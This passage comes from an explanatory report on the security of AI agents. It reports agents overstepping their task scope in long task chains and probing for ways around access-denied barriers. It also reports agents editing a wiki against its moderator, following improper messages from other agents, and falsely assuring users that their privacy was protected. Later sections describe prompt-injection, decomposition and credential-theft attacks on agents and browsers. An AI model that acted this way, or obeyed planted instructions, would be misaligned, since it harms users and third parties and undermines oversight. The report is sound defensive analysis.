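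Louck and colleagues propose checking a publisher's "standing", meaning its right to make claims about a particular subject. A publisher may describe its own package but has no standing to announce that a competitor's is dead. Software can check this without knowing whether the claim is true, because the registry records who owns each package. When the check was used to decide which descriptions to alter, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks that otherwise succeeded and changed none of 348 honest selections. It does not stop publishers from lying about their own packages, and it would also remove a true warning about a competitor.

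Fraudulent websites can also deceive an agent without hidden instructions. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam sites and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental. Each site showed a warning sign before the final step. One agent paid a $150 deposit to a private owner even though the site said the money would not count towards the rent.

Of the six models tested, GPT-5.6 Luna fell for the fewest scams (11 percent) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for the most (35 percent). When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the DeepSeek model recognised 98 percent of the scams, so it must have fallen for about a third of them despite being able to recognise them. Some agents noticed suspicious terms but treated the user's request as permission to accept them. Adding a one-sentence warning made the agents harder to deceive, but they also completed fewer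 tasks on legitimate sites.

These rates probably overstate the risk in leading products. Several of the models were small, cheap versions, and Wu and colleagues had to add the warning sign themselves on about half of the sites. The agents also had only short, neutral instructions, whereas commercial agents usually ask the user before paying. But asking helps only if the user examines the site more carefully than the agent did.

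Some companies already try to influence what assistants recommend. In February, Microsoft (2026) described "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites that carry hidden instructions for the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft, which sells security products, found over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, a count that includes attempts whether or not they influenced an assistant. A scanner might catch these prompts because they contain instructions. If one gets through, the only effect may be a slightly biased recommendation weeks later, in which case an action reviewer would have nothing to block.

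An agent can also leak private information through an ordinary click. Suppose an agent ordering groceries knows from the user's email that the user has diabetes. If it opens the shop's page for diabetics instead of the general page, the shop can guess that the user has diabetes. The test agents in *AgentTell* (2026) revealed private facts this way even when they had explicit privacy instructions, and they often assured the user that the user's privacy had been protected.

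Browsers normally prevent one site from reading another's data, but that rule doesn't help when an agent carries the information in its reasoning and reveals it by which link it chooses. OpenAI's Safe Url check wouldn't help either, because the linked pages are public. A choice among *n* links can reveal up to log₂ *n* bits, so a page with eight links could be used to sort visitors into eight groups. *AgentTell* recommends that agents choose the more general of two options when either would complete the task. Its test sites were simple and artificial, so the leaks may be more or less common on real ones.

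### Harm assembled from permitted pieces

Someone planning to defraud pensioners might ask for a polite letter in the style of a bank, a web form that collects account details, and a list of local retirement communities. Honest businesses ask for all of these. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls this a decomposition attack. The user splits a harmful aim *h* into requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ such that

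*q*₁ ∪ … ∪ *q*ₖ ⊨ *h*, but *q*ᵢ ⊭ *h* for every *i*.

An attacker can split a harmful task across several requests, none of which accomplishes it alone. A monitor that judges one message at a time can judge every message correctly and still miss the attack.

A monitor that reads the whole conversation has a better chance of preventing harm, if it acts in time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* defines a "harm window", which runs from when the agent first commits to anything harmful until it carries out the overall goal. An alarm within the window can still prevent the final harm, while a later one can only help investigators.

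An attacker can split the work across sessions, so that even a monitor with access to a whole conversation has only part of the attack. *Magnet* (2026) describes attacks in which each session receives only the output it needs from earlier ones, with no history or stated purpose, so no single agent's context ever contains the full plan.

Developers could look for patterns across sessions, but they can't check every combination of requests. A user with 200 past requests has 1,313,400 groups of three. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) therefore proposes retrieving related requests from a larger store and classifying them together. *Magnet* looks at the abilities a user has accumulated. Both approaches require developers to keep users' records, and an honest specialist may accumulate much the same abilities as an attacker.

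OpenAI accepted this risk for ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards, citing its novice study. It has since added a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with this safeguard on conversations about self-harm and violence, where often no single message reveals the user's intent.

No developer can see the requests a user sends to its competitors. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse in seven areas, including fraud and biology, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. Sharing intelligence helps once a company has identified an attacker, but not if each company has seen too little to become suspicious.

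### Risks OpenAI accepted in biology

OpenAI listed three other specific risks that remained when it released ChatGPT agent, and gave its reasons for accepting them.

The first threat was that OpenAI's policy might allow something dangerous. OpenAI considered this unlikely because the policy leans towards refusing too much, but a policy that is too strict overall can still be too lenient on one topic.

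Users might also briefly see forbidden information before the system blocked an answer, though OpenAI thought the information would rarely be detailed enough to act on. A patient user could record the screen and collect many of these fragments, but each blocked answer would give OpenAI another chance to notice the user's account.

Finally, trusted access makes safety depend partly on the organisations that receive it. OpenAI called the risk minimal because of its strict conditions and vetting, but it was still planning the programme and had not yet seen how well the vetting worked. Vetting also can't rule out a stolen login or an employee who later turns malicious. If each of 100 organisations had an independent 1 percent chance of such an incident in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). OpenAI would limit the damage by blocking weaponization help even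 for trusted users.

### Agents that work for a long time

An always-on agent may handle dozens of tasks for one user, and its permissions can change over time. A user who has the agent edit a budget on Monday may not want it to change the same file on Thursday. An action reviewer that finds Monday's permission in the record might approve Thursday's edit.

OpenAI tested whether dots stay within their limits over a series of tasks by giving them an initial task, five or ten related tasks and then a final one. The limits on what a dot could do often changed without the user saying so, and the dot had to infer the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. Dots exceeded their task with moderate consequences in 8.6 percent of samples with five intervening tasks and 19.7 percent with ten. OpenAI found no severe breach or data exfiltration.

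Longer chains give an agent more chances to overstep, but that may not explain the whole increase. If tasks were independent, a violation rate of 8.6 percent over seven tasks would imply about 1.3 percent per task and about 14 percent over twelve tasks. The observed rate is higher, which suggests that each task becomes riskier as the chain grows, although chance could explain the difference if the samples were small. Even at a constant 1.3 percent per task, a dot would overstep at least once in about 72 percent of 100-task chains.

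OpenAI described these moderate violations as actions that a reasonable user might not strongly object to, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks or editing a shared document, and noted that they also occur in ordinary Codex sessions. This is a fair reason not to treat the 19.7 percent as a rate of serious harm. But users give dots more tasks and watch them less, so small violations can accumulate for longer before anyone corrects them.

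Dots did better when someone stated the change. In another test, OpenAI altered the permissions or scope partway through a single task, and dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission. With only 17 such cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 16 percent. Even so, the results suggest having permissions expire when a task ends, so that the agent doesn't have to guess whether they still apply.

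Agents may also persist when they should stop. In a test of mostly low-stakes barriers, such as access-denied errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. Astra did not do this more often when given more simulated time. OpenAI ran the test without its surrounding safeguards, many of which would plausibly have stopped these attempts.

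Such persistence may harm people who are not users. Townsend (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*, reported that OpenAI agents made 15,000 to 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months and resisted a moderator's efforts to remove their posts. This was overreach, not prompt injection, and it happened before OpenAI launched dots. Confirmations protect the user who receives them, but the wiki's moderator had no chance to refuse the edits.

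Developers use monitors to catch some of this behaviour, but monitors that read a model's reasoning may become less dependable as models change.

### Messages from other agents

An agent on the open web may encounter other agents that request information or actions from it. Under the instruction hierarchy, their messages should have no more authority than the text of a web page, but in practice a model may trust another agent as it would a colleague.

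OpenAI also ran GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna through its message-board test, which it designed to provoke agents into following improper messages. The table gives the results for runs in which the model found the board.

| Model | Tried to communicate | Followed improper instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 0% |

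GPT-6 Sol and Astra tried to communicate about equally often, but only GPT-6 Sol carried out the requests in the messages. A customer who switched from Astra to GPT-6 Sol would therefore lose some protection, even though both models are from the same generation.

Agents may also try to contact each other. In a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at very difficult hacking problems, OpenAI found that 43 percent included speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them. Under 4 percent of Astra's attempts included such speculation, and in 0.2 percent Astra arguably tried to make contact.

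OpenAI's confirmation policy for dots restricts contact with agents outside their own ecosystem, which removes much of this risk. But the policy doesn't address what happens among agents working for the same user, and dots often delegate work to subagents. During internal testing, OpenAI had noticed unintended communication between one user's agents in Codex, but said none of its measurements covered it. In the earlier experiment with three CaMeL agents, planted text passed from one agent to another as if it were a user's request.

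### Weaknesses in released products

Outside researchers keep finding ways to attack agents that people already use. Much of this evidence comes from security vendors, which benefit when customers worry about such attacks. Their demonstrations can show that an attack is possible, but not how often it happens.

In June 2026, the security vendor LayerX published an attack on six AI browsers and browser plug-ins, including ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* reported that all six copied a user's login credentials and sent them to the attacker.

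LayerX had reported the flaw to the companies between October 2025 and January 2026, according to The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*. OpenAI fixed it in Atlas. Anthropic tried to patch its extension, but LayerX said the fix did not hold. Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and the makers of the Fellou, Genspark and Sigma browsers never replied. eSecurity Planet's *BioShocking AI* gives 30 October 2025 as the date of the report to OpenAI, so some vendors had more than seven months' notice.

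Perplexity responded differently to another vendor, Zenity. In March, Zenity (2026) disclosed flaws in Comet and other agentic browsers that let attackers silently take over the agent, read files on the user's computer and steal credentials, including from the password manager 1Password. The Decoder reported that Perplexity had used ordinary code to block Comet from opening local files, instead of leaving the decision to the model. Zenity praised this approach but found a way around the first version, and Perplexity released a second fix in February. 1Password added options to turn off automatic sign-in and to require confirmation, but some of the protections work only if users switch them on.

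In July, Manifold Security, also a vendor, reported that any other extension in a user's browser could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw critical if the user had let Claude act without asking, because Claude could then read the data silently (Constantin 2026, *AI agent security*). Training a model to distrust web pages does little against a flaw like this in the software around the model.

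Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for use against AI agents.

Planted instructions can also come from a company that the user has good reason to trust. In December, a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning instructions addressed to the AI agent using it. The instructions were to provide the user's login name and email, the address of the project's code repository, and the agent's task and operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The developer's agent did not hand over the data, and there is no public evidence that any other agent did.

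Alibaba Cloud said the responses were a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and that it would no longer send countermeasures as prompts. The Hacker News noted that the responses came over a connection with a valid certificate for the company's domain. A defence that accepts text because it comes from an official tool would have let them through, even though the user had only asked for routine information about a cloud account.

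### Models without the developer's safeguards

Developers can monitor requests and ban accounts only when people use a model through the developer's services. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, without monitoring. Even if the model was trained to refuse harmful requests, the person who downloaded it can retrain it to comply.

Open-weight models can be run without a provider's safeguards, which matters more for misuse than for prompt injection. A company running an open-weight agent has reason to add its own scanner, sandbox or data tracking to protect itself from outsiders, but a person who wants to use the model for harm does not. Blocking dangerous requests on commercial models therefore protects mainly against misuse that freely available models can't yet assist.

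### What developers do not publish

Users often can't tell how well a product covers any of these threats. In VentureBeat's comparison of three leading developers, only Anthropic reported attack success rates for each surface.

OpenAI has also retired two prompt injection tests, including one that covered connectors, which dots rely on. Outsiders can no longer use that test to see whether a later model has become more vulnerable to prompt injection through connectors.

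OpenAI publishes only a summary of the internal report that its leadership used to decide that the safeguards for dots were sufficient. The summary omits details that could help attackers, and OpenAI gave the same reason for withholding the prompt injection attacks found by ChatGPT agent's red teamers. This is a good reason to withhold the attacks themselves, but a weaker one for withholding how many attempts the testers made on each surface, how many succeeded, how serious the results were and how long the repairs took. OpenAI said that the attacks human testers found against dots were "often difficult to reproduce", which could mean that they worked once in three tries or once in 300.
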